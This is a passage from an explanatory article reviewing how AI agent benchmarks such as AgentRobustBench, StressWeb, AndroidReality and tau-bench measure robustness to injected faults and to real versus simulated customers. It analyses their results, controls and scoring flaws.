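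A newer, small test by Feng and colleagues included Time. With the plain loop, DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 21.9% of the scenarios, Gemini 3 Flash 25.0% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 28.1%, all far above the best 2025 result of 8.5%. Better models probably don't explain the whole improvement. On Meta's leaderboard, DeepSeek-V3.1 Terminus, a close predecessor of V3.2, scored 1.9% on Time, 43.1% on Execution and 32.5% on Adaptability. In the newer test, V3.2 scored lower on Execution (34.4%) and Adaptability (21.9%) but more than ten times as high on Time. A better model would more likely have improved on all three. An improvement only on Time suggests faster servers or a different treatment of the clock, and the instant-mode experiment showed that the clock alone can change a score by more than 30 points.

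## AgentRobustBench: faults copied from deployed software

AgentRobustBench applies one disturbance at a time, unlike Gaia2's Noise split. Zhou and colleagues used 22 types of disturbance to make 3,522 versions of 199 short tasks from five existing tests of tool use.

Each task needs a single correct response. The agent reads a request and a list of tools, typically three to eight, and writes a tool call, such as a capital-city lookup with the argument "Brazil". A program compares that call with the correct one. These tasks demand almost no planning, so task length does not explain why an agent solves the clean version but fails the disturbed one.

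### From bug reports to tests

Zhou and colleagues tied every disturbance to a bug report on the code-sharing site GitHub or to a published study. Most of the reports concern software for building agents. For 18 of the 22 disturbances, a single report describes the fault directly. For the other four, the team combined a related report with published measurements.

The mildest group of disturbances is noisy text. In one bug report, a user mistyped a name, the model copied the typo into the name of the tool it tried to call, and the program crashed. The benchmark reproduces this fault by putting two to four typos into the request, as in "Find teh type of gene mutaiton". Other disturbances in this group reword the request or the tools' documentation without changing the meaning.

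Another group of faults involves duplicate tools. OpenAI's toolkit for agents had frozen when two servers each offered it a tool with the same name. In the benchmark, a tool list that contains AddAgenda gets a second tool with that name, which might lack a description or list the wrong inputs.

A misleading description caused a bug in a server for network records, where a badly described filter returned every record instead of a selection. In the benchmark, a user who wants a lunch added to the agenda also asks for "a cost-effective option". The tool list now has two similar tools, and the wrong one may have a name ending in "_Budget" even though its description gives a higher price. In other versions, the name is misleading about speed instead.

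The last group is runtime errors, which occur when a tool runs. LangChain, a popular toolkit for agents, set no time limit on requests by default, so an agent could wait forever for a slow tool. In the benchmark, the agent makes the correct call to look up the capital of Brazil, and the test program replies that the call timed out. The agent gets one more turn. It passes if it repeats the call, and fails if it gives up or calls something else. The benchmark tests five other error messages the same way.

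The benchmark copies the causes of these faults more closely than their effects. A frozen toolkit stops every model, however capable, but a duplicate tool in the benchmark only makes it harder to choose the right tool. The typos are also milder than the one in the bug report, because Zhou and colleagues told the model that generated them to leave technical terms and proper nouns unchanged.

### Where the models lost points

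The team tested 21 models. Twenty of them have between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, which is what the "B" in their names counts), and the other is OpenAI's o4-mini. The losses were very uneven:

| Kind of disturbance | Typical gap |
|---|---|
| Noisy text | under 5 points |
| Duplicate tools | 10 to 20 points |
| Runtime errors | about 30 points |
| Misleading descriptions | about 40 points |

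These averages hide large differences within each group. Typos cost 8 points on average and as many as 13, while rewording cost about 2 points or less, which pulls the figure for noisy text down. Zhou and colleagues write that the kinds of runtime error differ little compared with the models, but averaging their detailed results over the 21 models gives a different impression:

| Message after the first call | Average gap |
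|---|---|
| Login invalid or expired | 49 points |
| Too many requests | 43 points |
| Reply in an unexpected format | 30 points |
| Server error | 23 points |
| Timeout | 15 points |
| Unreadable reply | 14 points |

The two messages that lowered scores the most account for more than half of the total loss, and an immediate retry makes least sense for those two. If a login has expired, the same call will fail again, so a good assistant would tell the user, but the benchmark scores that as giving up. After a timeout, when retrying is reasonable, the average model lost only 15 points. So the 30-point figure overstates how badly these models handle runtime errors.

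The figure for misleading descriptions has a similar problem. Two of the six versions change the correct answer, which a disturbance is not supposed to do. When the user asks for the capital of Brazil, the list contains the original tool, `country_info.capital`, and a new one called `cou_info.cap`. The benchmark counts only the new one as correct, so an agent that picks the obvious tool scores zero. These two versions lower scores by 55 points on average, compared with 31 for the other four. For o4-mini, the drops are 60 and 13 points. Without these two versions, misleading descriptions would be about as harmful as runtime errors.

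Even the other four versions make the task a little harder, because the user now wants the cheapest or quickest tool and the agent has to compare descriptions. A control with the same request but accurately named tools would separate the effect of that comparison from that of the misleading name. The clean score is also an imperfect baseline, because these tests leave out the source of 51 of the 199 clean tasks.

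### A better model can lose more

LoopTool is a family of models that its makers trained for tool use. The larger version does better on clean tasks and worse after a runtime error:

| | Clean | After a runtime error | Gap | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoopTool-8B | 71.4% | 41.8% | 29.6 points | 59% |
| LoopTool-32B | 77.9% | 38.3% | 39.6 points | 49% |

After a runtime error, the 32B model solves fewer tasks than the 8B model, so its higher clean score explains only part of the wider gap. Much of the difference comes from timeouts, which lower the 8B model's score by 1.5 points and the 32B model's by 23.6. The gap for misleading descriptions also grew, from 42.9 to 50.9 points. Each gap has a margin of error of 6 or 7 points, so the exact amount of growth is uncertain.

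Other families don't follow this pattern. In MUA-RL, another family trained for tool use, the runtime-error gap was 22.9 points at 8B and 21.8 at 32B. In Alibaba's general-purpose Qwen3 models, it was 29.3 points at 8B, 25.0 at 14B and 37.7 at 32B. Size seems to help with duplicate tools, which didn't lower the largest MUA-RL model's score. But neither a model's size nor its clean score predicts its runtime-error gap.

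### Training a small model on disturbed tasks

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether training on disturbed tasks helps. They started from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, and followed the published ToolRL recipe, which uses GRPO and rewards the model for well-formed tool calls and, more heavily, for correct ones. They replaced ToolRL's 4,000 clean training tasks with 3,984 disturbed ones and used 79 of those to choose the best version of the model. The tasks were drawn evenly from 16 disturbances: noisy text, duplicate tools and misleading descriptions. They call the method ToolRL-DR, after domain randomization in robotics.

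The training tasks leave out runtime errors because they are fixed texts that end with the model's first call, so no tool ever runs or returns an error. Any improvement in the model's handling of runtime errors would have to come from practice with something else.

Another model trained on a mix of half clean and half disturbed tasks. The table compares the two models with the starting model and with ToolRL's published model, which trained only on clean tasks.

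| | Clean | Noisy text gap | Duplicate tools gap | Misleading descriptions gap | Runtime errors gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 60.8% | 1.4 | 19.5 | 44.6 | 23.7 |
| Clean training | 63.8% | 2.0 | 14.3 | 45.0 | 31.5 |
| Half disturbed | 65.8% | 4.9 | 15.2 | 36.4 | 23.2 |
| All disturbed | 64.3% | 0.9 | 14.7 | 33.1 | 23.1 |

Compared with clean training, fully disturbed training cut the gap for misleading descriptions from 45.0 to 33.1 points and the gap for runtime errors from 31.5 to 23.1, without lowering clean accuracy. Duplicate tools were as harmful as before, even though the model had been trained with them. Zhou and colleagues suspect that a 3B model is too small to tell the duplicates apart.

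A smaller experiment tested whether training on some disturbances helps with others. One model trained on noisy text and duplicate tools, and another trained on an equally large set that also included misleading descriptions. On tasks with misleading descriptions, the first model scored 23.0% and the second scored 30.3%, compared with 18.8% for the model trained on clean data. Training on other disturbances therefore helped, but including misleading descriptions in the training helped more.

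#### Did the model learn to try again?

The proposed explanation for the improvement on runtime errors is that disturbed training made the model more persistent. The clean-trained model often gave up after an error. In one case, it correctly requested a bank balance, but when the call timed out, it asked the user for the account token again instead of retrying.

Zhou and colleagues sorted the failures on the 1,194 runtime-error tests (199 tasks with six messages each). The counts in the last column follow from the percentages they report:

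| | Clean training | All disturbed |
|---|---|---|
| Failed tests | 808 | 702 |
| Made no tool call | 380 | about 240 |
| Made a wrong tool call | 428 | about 462 |

The model with disturbed training gave up about 140 times less often. Some of the extra attempts were wrong calls, but most of the change was an increase in successes. This fits the explanation, but it would also fit a model that had just become more likely to call a tool in any situation.

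Another possible reading is that disturbed training mostly prevented the model from losing a skill it already had. The starting model's runtime-error gap was 23.7 points, almost the same as after disturbed training, while clean training widened the gap to 31.5. After a "too many requests" message, the starting model and the model with disturbed training both succeeded 19.1% of the time, compared with 7.0% for the clean-trained model. A version that learned by imitating clean examples, without reinforcement learning, succeeded after only about 2% of runtime errors. A model trained where every first call works may learn that it never needs to retry.

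Disturbed training raised success after runtime errors from the starting model's 37.1% to 41.2%, but clean accuracy rose by nearly as much, from 60.8% to 64.3%. Sorting the starting model's failures in the same way would help show whether training increased persistence or only preserved it. Several training runs per condition would also help, because the published margins of error account for the choice of test tasks but not for random variation between training runs.

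Persistence also matters more when a fault lasts. When the timeout could recur up to three times, the clean-trained model's success fell from 47.7% to 14.6%. Zhou and colleagues report that test only for the clean-trained model, so it is unknown whether the model trained with disturbances would keep trying longer.

### Typos against missing identifiers

People misspell words and leave out details that a computer needs. AgentRobustBench covers misspellings, but its rewording keeps every name, number and date. Calendar Gym, a simulated calendar service with more than 25 tools, shows what can happen when details are missing.

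Turing, a company that sells training environments, built the environment for OpenEnv, an open framework from Meta and Hugging Face, and describes it in *Evaluating Tool-Using Agents in Production-Oriented Environments with OpenEnv* (2026). In one scenario, the agent must give Alice access to Bob's project calendar. Agents succeeded 89% of the time when the request contained the calendar's exact identifier and 41% of the time when it described the calendar in ordinary words. OpenEnv's maintainers give the figures for the same tasks as roughly 90% and 40% in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Training agents for real-world tasks with OpenEnv* (2026).

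That loss of 48 points is about six times the average loss from typos in AgentRobustBench. But a typo doesn't change the agent's task, so "Find teh type of gene mutaiton" requires the same tool call as the correct spelling. With "Bob's project calendar", the agent has to list the calendars, work out which of several (such as "bob-development" and "bob-personal") the user means, and check the choice before changing the permissions. According to Turing, agents that failed at this took the first match without checking, looked up the same thing repeatedly, or invented identifiers. As with Mei Davis's missing order number, the more realistic request also makes the task longer and harder.

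A rough calculation suggests that the extra steps alone don't explain the drop. If looking up the calendar and checking it each succeeded 89% of the time, as the whole explicit task did, success would fall to 0.89 × 0.89 × 0.89, or about 70%. The remaining 29 points would then come from having to decide which calendar the user means. But nobody has measured how reliable those steps are. A control that gave the calendar's exact title would keep the lookup and remove the vagueness.

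Turing also sorted 500 failed tool calls. In 51% the agent chose the right tool but gave it the wrong inputs, in 23% it chose the wrong tool, and in 18% it made the right calls in the wrong order. Timeouts, login errors and everything else made up the remaining 8%. In this environment, these mistakes greatly outnumbered runtime errors, which are the subject of six of AgentRobustBench's disturbances. Turing doesn't say which models made the calls, so the figures may not hold for current models.

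### What a guaranteed fault leaves out

AgentRobustBench injects a runtime error into every runtime test. This makes the comparison between models fair because all of them are tested with the same fault at the same moment. But the resulting gap only describes what happens after a fault occurs. It doesn't show how common the fault is, and neither does a bug report, which only proves that the fault exists.

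Suppose that 5% of calls time out and a third of users make typos. For an agent that makes one call per task, timeouts would lower the success rate by less than 1 point, because the average 15-point drop applies to only one task in twenty. Typos, with their 8-point drop, would lower it by nearly 3 points. In this hypothetical case, typos would reduce success more than timeouts in practice, even though their effect in the benchmark is smaller.

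The expected loss also depends on the length of the task. An agent that makes 20 calls would encounter at least one timeout in 64% of its tasks. If its score on those tasks dropped by the same 15 points, its overall score would fall by about 10 points. The actual loss could be smaller, because an agent with turns to spare can recover, or larger, because an unnoticed failure can spoil everything that follows. A benchmark with one call and one retry can't measure either effect.

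Another limit is that none of the 21 models was a leading one in 2026, and the training experiment used only a 3B model with about 4,000 tasks. Zhou and colleagues leave open whether the recipe works for larger models. They also tested nearly all disturbances one at a time. The one combination they report, a typo plus a misleading label, gave a success rate of 6.9%, the same as the misleading label alone. This result is weak evidence about combinations, because the success rate with the misleading label was already too low for the typo to reduce it much.

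### Multi-step tasks on websites

In *StressWeb*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested larger models on longer tasks. They generated ten working websites, including a shop, an email service and a ride-hailing service, and wrote 149 tasks that span several pages. Eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, attempted every task under clean conditions and under six disturbances, with a limit of 100 steps. The score is the share of checkpoints passed, such as reaching the right page or filling in a form correctly, so an agent gets credit for partial progress.

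The table averages the scores of the eight models.

| Condition | Checkpoints passed | Gap | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 53.9% | | |
| Clutter in the page's code | 49.9% | 4.0 points | 93% |
| Resized, rotated or shifted elements | 45.8% | 8.1 points | 85% |
| Actions that fail at random | 46.2% | 7.7 points | 86% |
| Pop-ups | 43.0% | 10.9 points | 80% |
| Double click needed, with a notice | 31.3% | 22.6 points | 58% |
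| Double click needed, no notice | 26.2% | 27.7 points | 49% |

The disturbances rank in much the same order of harm as in AgentRobustBench. Messy presentation does little harm, and the worst disturbance makes a familiar control behave in an unfamiliar way, much as a misleading tool name does. Execution faults, however, did less damage here than a single runtime error did in AgentRobustBench. Every action had a 35% chance of failing, so an agent would meet many failures in each task, yet the average loss was under 8 points. This may be because agents on these websites could retry as often as the step limit allowed.

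Repeating an action doesn't help when the rules have changed. If a button needs a double click, more single clicks will only select it. Agents repeated an identical action at least once in 58% of clean runs, and in 96% of runs where the double-click rule applied and they weren't told about it. In one of the latter runs, an agent performed the same action 92 times in a row. Training a model to be more persistent could make it do worse here, unless it also learns to notice when its actions have no effect. Telling the agents about the rule raised the average by only 5 points.

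Bai and colleagues argue that the disturbances didn't make the tasks harder, because people completed all of them in every condition. This is a good control, and more than most such benchmarks offer. But people could complete every task even if the tasks had become slightly harder, and they did need more steps when actions failed at random, an average of 10.3 instead of 7.0. The agents had less room for extra steps. They already averaged 62 under clean conditions and 91 with the unannounced double-click rule, so some probably ran out of steps before they could work out what to do.

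These models missed 46% of checkpoints on undisturbed websites, in tasks that take a person seven steps, and 54% when actions failed at random. Most of the misses in the disturbed runs would therefore probably have happened anyway. Only the double-click rule added losses comparable to those on undisturbed websites.

### Phones, where a changed screen hurts most

The order partly reverses on a simulated phone. *AndroidReality* (Liu, Da and colleagues, 2026) adds one of 24 disturbances to each of the 116 tasks in an existing benchmark, AndroidWorld. Some disturbances change the screen, such as by rotating it or shrinking its contents. Others delay or drop the agent's actions, or interrupt the agent with advertisements, permission requests and notifications. The team tested eight open models with 2B to 32B parameters, all specialized in operating screens.

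Overall success fell by 13 to 36 points. The upper end of that range is doubtful because the clean baselines for two of the models appear to be scores their makers published rather than new runs on the same setup. The other six models, all from the GUI-Owl family, lost 13 to 25 points.

Liu and colleagues report that changed screens caused the largest and most consistent losses, and action faults the smallest. This is probably because these phone agents look at a screenshot and give the coordinates of the point they want to tap. When the layout shifts, an agent often taps where the button would normally be, sees no effect, and taps the same spot again, sometimes dozens of times. The agents in StressWeb also received the page's code and could click a button by its label, which still works after the button has moved. So whether a change in appearance harms an agent depends on how the agent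 locates things on the screen.

The same habit of repeating an action protects these agents from action faults, because a dropped tap usually works the next time. The faults were also mild. By default, the software delayed 15% of actions by 1.5 seconds and dropped 8%, compared with 35% dropped in StressWeb.

The ranking of the disturbances is less firm than the overall loss. The number of tasks per group was small, with 44 for changed screens, 28 for action faults and 44 for interruptions. Two sizes of the same model came out in opposite orders:

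| Loss on each group of tasks | Changed screen | Action faults | Interruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUI-Owl-1.5-4B | 25.0 points | 12.5 points | 2.3 points |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 13.6 points | 19.6 points | 26.1 points |

This is partly because the 4B model solved only 32% of the tasks in the interruption group to begin with, so its score there could not fall as far.

Interruptions produced failures that a test with a single call would miss. In one run, a security pop-up appeared during a task to record an audio clip. The agent opened the security settings and never returned to the task. In other runs, the agent closed the pop-up correctly but then started over, resumed at the wrong point, or declared the task finished. The same agents had solved those tasks without an interruption.

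Liu and colleagues then tried a remedy that needs no training. Before every action, the model answers questions such as whether it is repeating itself, whether its last action worked, and whether something is blocking the screen. If it finds a problem, it gets a few steps to fix it. With GUI-Owl-7B, this reduced the number of failed tasks from 60 to 50 under disturbances and from 44 to 35 under clean conditions. A difference of nine or ten tasks on one model could partly be luck, but the remedy helped almost equally in both conditions, so the gap between them shrank only from 16 tasks to 15. The disturbances had drawn attention to the agent's habit of acting without checking the result, which was already making it fail tasks on an undisturbed phone.

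## τ-bench with real people in place of simulated customers

In customer service, much of an agent's difficulty comes from the customer. Two research groups have run matched comparisons that replace *τ-bench*'s simulated customers with real people.

### A customer with one correct outcome

The task with Mei Davis and her water bottle is one of 115 retail tasks. Another 50 are set at an airline, where customers book, change and cancel flights. The simulated customer doesn't see the company's policy, so it may ask for something the policy forbids, as real customers do.

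The database check allows only one correct outcome. If an instruction left out the payment method, the simulated customer might choose a gift card in one run and a credit card in the next, and the databases would differ. Yao and colleagues therefore ran each task, read the transcript, rewrote the instruction and repeated this until they found no ambiguity. The drawback of this exact scoring is that all of the customer's wishes must be settled in advance.

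Most failures with simulated customers came from the task itself. Yao and colleagues examined 40 failed retail conversations with GPT-4o and traced four to flaws in the customer's instruction. In over half of the other 36, the agent got a detail wrong, for example by choosing the wrong lamp from a large inventory. In about a quarter it made a wrong decision under the shop's rules, and in about a fifth it completed only part of a request. The retail and airline domains test different skills. Removing the policy from GPT-4o's instructions lowered its score by only 4 points in retail, where common sense is usually enough, but by 22 points at the airline, which has intricate rules about baggage and refunds.

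### A customer who has to press the buttons

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), the successor to τ-bench, adds a telecom company whose customers have tools of their own. If a customer's phone has no data connection, the agent can look up her account and enable roaming, but it has to talk her through the steps only she can take, such as turning off airplane mode or restarting the phone. The tasks are built from small faults, each with a function that creates it, an action that fixes it and a test that confirms the fix. Combining these faults gave 2,285 tasks, of which the benchmark uses 114.

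This design comes close to the two-by-two comparison of difficulty and conditions, because testers can vary how many actions a task needs and can remove the customer. Without a customer, the agent gets a written summary of the problem and operates the phone itself. Guiding a simulated customer instead lowered success by 18 points for GPT-4.1 and 25 points for o4-mini. Success also fell as tasks needed more actions, and with a customer it was close to zero above seven actions.

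Having a customer lowered the agent's success rate by 30–40 points on short tasks but by under 20 on long ones, where the agent succeeded less often even without a customer. The summary also includes what counts as success, so some of the 18 or 25 points may have been lost because the agent lacked that information rather than because of trouble with communication.

Simulated customers can also make a task impossible. Annotators found mistakes by the simulated customer in 47% of airline conversations, 40% of retail ones and 16% of telecom ones. Most were harmless, but they prevented the agent from completing the task in 13% of airline conversations, 12% of retail ones and 6% of telecom ones. Barres and colleagues credit the lower telecom rates to the simulated customer's tools, which limit its actions and report the state of its phone.

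### 451 people take the customer's part

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University ran the original 165 tasks with human customers. They recruited 451 adults in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid study participants. Each participant saw a customer's instruction next to a chat window, played that customer with an agent based on GPT-5.2, typed a stop command when the job seemed done, and then took a survey. Three people played each task, producing 495 conversations. The researchers also had 31 language models play the same customers with the same agent.

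They compared four kinds of behavior. The table gives examples from GPT-4o and from UserLM-8B, a small model trained to imitate users.

| | People | Simulated customer |
|---|---|---|
| Style: turns of three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Style: turns with a polite word such as "please" | 15.3% | 49.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Information: names, numbers and other identifiers per turn | 2.6 | 4.8 (UserLM-8B) |
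| Clarification: turns that express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% (GPT-4o) |
| Reaction to errors: turns that change approach | 8.4% | 19.1% (GPT-4o) |

In one task, a person and GPT-4o each played a customer who wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and ZIP code, the person typed just those, while GPT-4o wrote full sentences and mentioned that it didn't remember the order number. The person took eight turns to finish and GPT-4o took three. Simulated customers tend to say more at the start. On a subset of 50 tasks, GPT-5-mini used 43% of its words in its first two turns, compared with 32% for people.

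The models err in different directions on clarification. GPT-4o hedged twice as often as people did, even when its instruction was clear. UserLM-8B hedged in only 3.0% of turns and used words of certainty in 10.6%, ten times the human rate.

In one airline task, the agent made an error and had the wrong booking. The real person repeated "Wrong reservation", while GPT-4o, as the simulated customer, apologized and asked the agent to add three bags to the booking anyway. The figures for this behavior are weaker evidence than the example, because they come from a search for certain words and phrases in all of the customer's turns, not only in those that followed a mistake. The pattern also varies by model. On the subset of 50 tasks, GPT-5-mini changed its approach less often than people did.

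### The User-Sim Index

The Carnegie Mellon team combined these measures into a score from 0 to 100, the User-Sim Index. For a measure with value $M$ for the model and $H$ for people, the similarity is

$$\mathrm{Dice} = 100 \times \frac{2\min(M, H)}{M + H}.$$

For very short turns, GPT-4o gets $100 \times 2 \times 1.0 / (1.0 + 29.0)$, or about 7. Averaging the measures within each kind of behavior gives four scores, $D_1$ to $D_4$. A fifth score reflects how closely the agent's success rates with the simulator match its success rates with people. The researchers sort tasks into five levels of difficulty, take the difference between the two rates at each level, ignoring its sign, and average the differences, weighted by the number of tasks. They call the result the expected calibration error, or ECE. The last score, Eval, measures how well the model's answers to the survey match people's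 answers. The index is the average of all six:

$$\mathrm{USI} = \frac{D_1 + D_2 + D_3 + D_4 + 100(1 - \mathrm{ECE}) + \mathrm{Eval}}{6}$$

The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7.

| | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style | 87.4 | 45.1 | 26.4 |
| Information | 97.9 | 86.6 | 71.2 |
| Clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 | 50.8 |
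| Reaction to errors | 93.5 | 87.6 | 48.9 |
| Agent's success rates | 91.9 | 88.1 | 91.9 |
| Survey answers | 97.4 | 74.3 | 72.7 |
| User-Sim Index | 92.7 | 76.0 | 60.3 |

About two thirds of DeepSeek's shortfall comes from style and survey answers, and only 4% from the agent's success rates. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a much lower index, but the agent's success rates with it differed from those with people no more than they differed between two groups of people. So a developer who wants to know how often an agent will fail shouldn't choose a simulator by its index alone. The researchers call the index a summary and recommend reporting its parts separately.

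Making a simulator sound more human can make its success rates less accurate. *CUEing User Simulators* (Kantharuban and Mueller, 2026) reused 483 of the human conversations, in which the agent succeeded 61% of the time. When GPT-5.4 Mini played the customer with a plain prompt, the agent's success rate differed from that figure by 9 points. A method that gives the model a detailed persona made it much harder to tell from a person, but the error grew to 22 points.

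The Carnegie Mellon team got a similar result when they told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration. On 50 tasks, the model became less polite, as intended, but it hedged twice as often as people and its ECE rose from 0.18 to 0.29. The team tested only one prompt on one model, so a better prompt might still work.

### How much easier simulated customers are

The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It did better with most general-purpose models as customers, and its highest success rate with any of them was 77.8%, which is 14.2 points higher than with people. The agent failed 36.4% of the time with people and 22.2% of the time with that model, so the simulation missed about two in five failures. A typical general-purpose model inflates success by less.

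Agents succeeded less often with the four simulators trained specifically to imitate people or users, including UserLM-8B, than with real people. The researchers attribute this to the simulators' trouble following complicated instructions, not to greater realism.

They attribute the inflation to an "easy mode" that most simulators create by volunteering information, cooperating despite mistakes and never losing patience. This is plausible, but replacing the simulated customer with a real person changes all these behaviors at once, so it doesn't show which of them matter.

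*UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) offers some evidence against the claim that simulated customers make tasks easier by volunteering information. It tested GPT-5.5 as the agent on 375 tasks from the *τ²-bench* software and changed only the simulated customer. Average success ranged from 64.4% to 79.6% across seven simulators. A language model also checked whether each simulator had followed its own instructions. The most common violation was giving information before the agent asked for it, and the agent's success was about 4 points lower in those conversations. Simulated customers abandoned their goal or stopped too early less often, but success was about 50 points lower when they did.

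These comparisons are rough because the conversations with and without a violation involve different tasks, and each simulator attempted each task only once. Jain and Sandhu also measured how well the simulators followed instructions, not how closely they resembled people. Still, their results suggest that customers' talkativeness explains little of the variation in GPT-5.5's success.

Early disclosure may matter more in training. In successful runs, the agent made about one fewer tool call on average when the customer had said too much. During training, it would earn the same reward with less practice at finding information. Jain and Sandhu did not train an agent to test whether this makes it worse with customers who volunteer less.

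### When hard tasks aren't hard with people

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) reports a second human study, with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria and GPT-4o as the agent. Before involving people, the team tried four models as the customer on all 115 retail tasks. The agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer to 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. Each figure is an average of three runs that varied by about 3.5 points, so chance could explain some of the difference but probably not all of it.

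For the human study they chose 18 retail tasks by difficulty. They ran each task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, then picked three tasks at each of six success rates, from 0% to 100%. The average with simulated customers was therefore exactly 50%. With participants in the United States it was 45.2%, but the small overall difference hides larger ones:

| | Simulated customers | People in the United States |
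|---|---|---|
| Hardest tasks | 0% | 30.8% |
| Moderately hard tasks | 60% | 39.0% |
| All 18 tasks | 50% | 45.2% |

On the hardest tasks, the agent succeeded less often with simulated customers than with real people, but on moderately hard tasks it succeeded more often with simulated ones. The published averages imply that at the other four difficulty levels, its success rate was about 10 points lower with people than in simulation.

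This is a problem for a builder who raises only difficulty. Builders usually find hard tasks by running an agent in simulation and keeping the tasks it fails. The two groups of tasks in the table were 60 points apart in simulation but only 8 points apart with people. Some of the "hard" tasks may be hard mainly because the simulated customer handles them badly, in which case training on them would teach the agent to cope with that simulator. The builder might also neglect the moderately hard tasks, which look more than half solved in simulation but still cause trouble with people. Adding harder tasks wouldn't correct either mistake, because they would all use the same simulated customer.

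However, part of the result for the hardest tasks comes from how the team selected them. An agent that solves a task 20% of the time will fail five times in a row about a third of the time. So some of the tasks that scored 0% would probably have scored higher on a second set of runs, even with the same simulated customer. Selection doesn't explain the fall from 60% to 39.0%, but that figure is based on only three tasks.

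The difficulty levels are also unstable. When Seshadri and colleagues told the simulated customer to be less polite and reran the tasks, 11 of the 18 moved to a different level. They take this as a sign of sensitivity to the prompt, but a task that the agent solves half the time would change level in about three out of four repeats even with the same prompt.

### Who caused the failures

Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people, matched by difficulty, and judged who was responsible. These counts follow from their percentages:

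| Cause of the failure | Simulated customers | People |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | 22 | 11 |
| Customer | 18 | 28 |
| Both | 1 | 5 |
| Other | 4 | 1 |

A developer who saw only the failures with simulated customers would mostly work on the agent's own mistakes. The failures with real people suggest working on how the agent handles customers who misunderstand something or answer only part of a question.

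Participants had a script to follow, so a task could fail because of the customer's mistake. A participant who accepts a different lamp from the one in the instructions fails the task, but a real customer who does so may have changed her mind. Some of the lower success with people could therefore reflect imperfect acting instead of weakness in the agent. The Carnegie Mellon team reduced this problem by having a language model screen the conversations for poor role-playing. In a test on 51 conversations, the model rejected 6 of the 40 that a researcher considered acceptable. If it tended to reject awkward customers, the remaining participants would seem more like simulated customers than real people are.

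### Differences between groups of speakers

*Lost in Simulation* also compared two groups in the United States, white speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with the first group and 39.4% with the second. The difference remained statistically significant after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Among participants aged 55 and over, the success rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, though the second figure comes from only 22 people.

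The agent chose the right action but gave it the wrong inputs in 39.0% of tasks with speakers of African American Vernacular English, compared with 25.2% for the other group. The study can't separate the effect of dialect from other differences between the groups. Researchers could do so by having the same people write in both dialects, or by translating the same messages between them.

The success rate among people aged 18 to 34 was 46.2% in India, 43.7% in Nigeria and 43.5% in Kenya, and the differences between countries were not statistically significant. The simulated average of 50% was close to the result for speakers of Standard American English but too high for every other group. An agent could score higher in simulation without improving for the customers it serves worst.

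### Role-players, older agents and scoring errors

Participants in both studies played assigned roles for pay, so they had little reason to lose interest or leave. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) used 2,790 real conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service. At several points in a sample of these conversations, a language model wrote the customer's next message, and Chen compared it with what the customer had written. Among customers who never paid, 25.1% of the real messages showed resistance, compared with 13.5% of the simulated ones. For customers who did pay, the model was close to reality.

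Role-playing studies can't detect this kind of error, so they may understate how much simulators differ from real customers. The effect could be smaller in customer service, where someone with a broken air purifier has a reason to stay in the conversation.

The age of the agents is another limitation. GPT-4o dates from May 2024, and GPT-5.2, though much newer, is no longer a leading model. Agents in late 2026 may cope better with terse or confused customers, which would reduce the inflation. Jain and Sandhu found that the choice of simulator still matters for GPT-5.5, a more recent agent, but their study didn't include human customers.

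The scoring has known errors too. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks in *τ-bench* and 6% of the retail tasks. In some tasks the correct outcome is to leave the database unchanged, for example because the policy forbids the request, and the check scores no answer the same as a proper refusal. The successor has the same problem on some tasks, according to *Veritas* (2026). Because the human and simulated customers in the Carnegie Mellon study had identical tasks, the difference between 63.6% and 77.8% is more trustworthy than either number.

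The participants often disagreed with the automatic check. They considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that failed it, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those that passed. Not all of these disagreements are scoring errors. A customer can't see the database, so she may be happy with an agent that changed the wrong order. She may also report a failure when the agent correctly refused her request.

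### The case for keeping simulators

Simulated customers are cheap, costing about 6 cents per task in the *τ²-bench* experiments, and can repeat the same task as often as a developer likes. They remain common in new benchmarks. For example, in *τ^τ-Bench*, Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026) ask coding agents to build a whole customer-service agent and score the result with simulated users.

The Carnegie Mellon team also wants to keep using simulators for fast, repeatable experiments and broad comparisons of models. It suggests testing many agents with simulators, then having people complete a smaller set of tasks that covers every domain and includes easy and hard cases. If the agents rank in the same order with people, developers can have more confidence in the simulator comparisons.

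Each human study used only one agent, so neither tested whether agents rank in the same order with real customers as with simulated ones. If simulators inflate every agent's score equally, the ranking will still be right. It could be wrong if some agents depend more than others on patient customers who explain themselves well.

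## METR's software tasks: length and messiness scored separately

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, mostly uses tasks that involve no customer. The agent gets written instructions and a computer, and a program scores the result. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) rated the same tasks for how long they take a skilled person and for how "messy" they are, meaning how many awkward features of real work they contain. They used both ratings to estimate how much each one hurts an agent's performance. The estimate compares different tasks, so it is weaker evidence than a matched comparison.

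### How long a task takes a person

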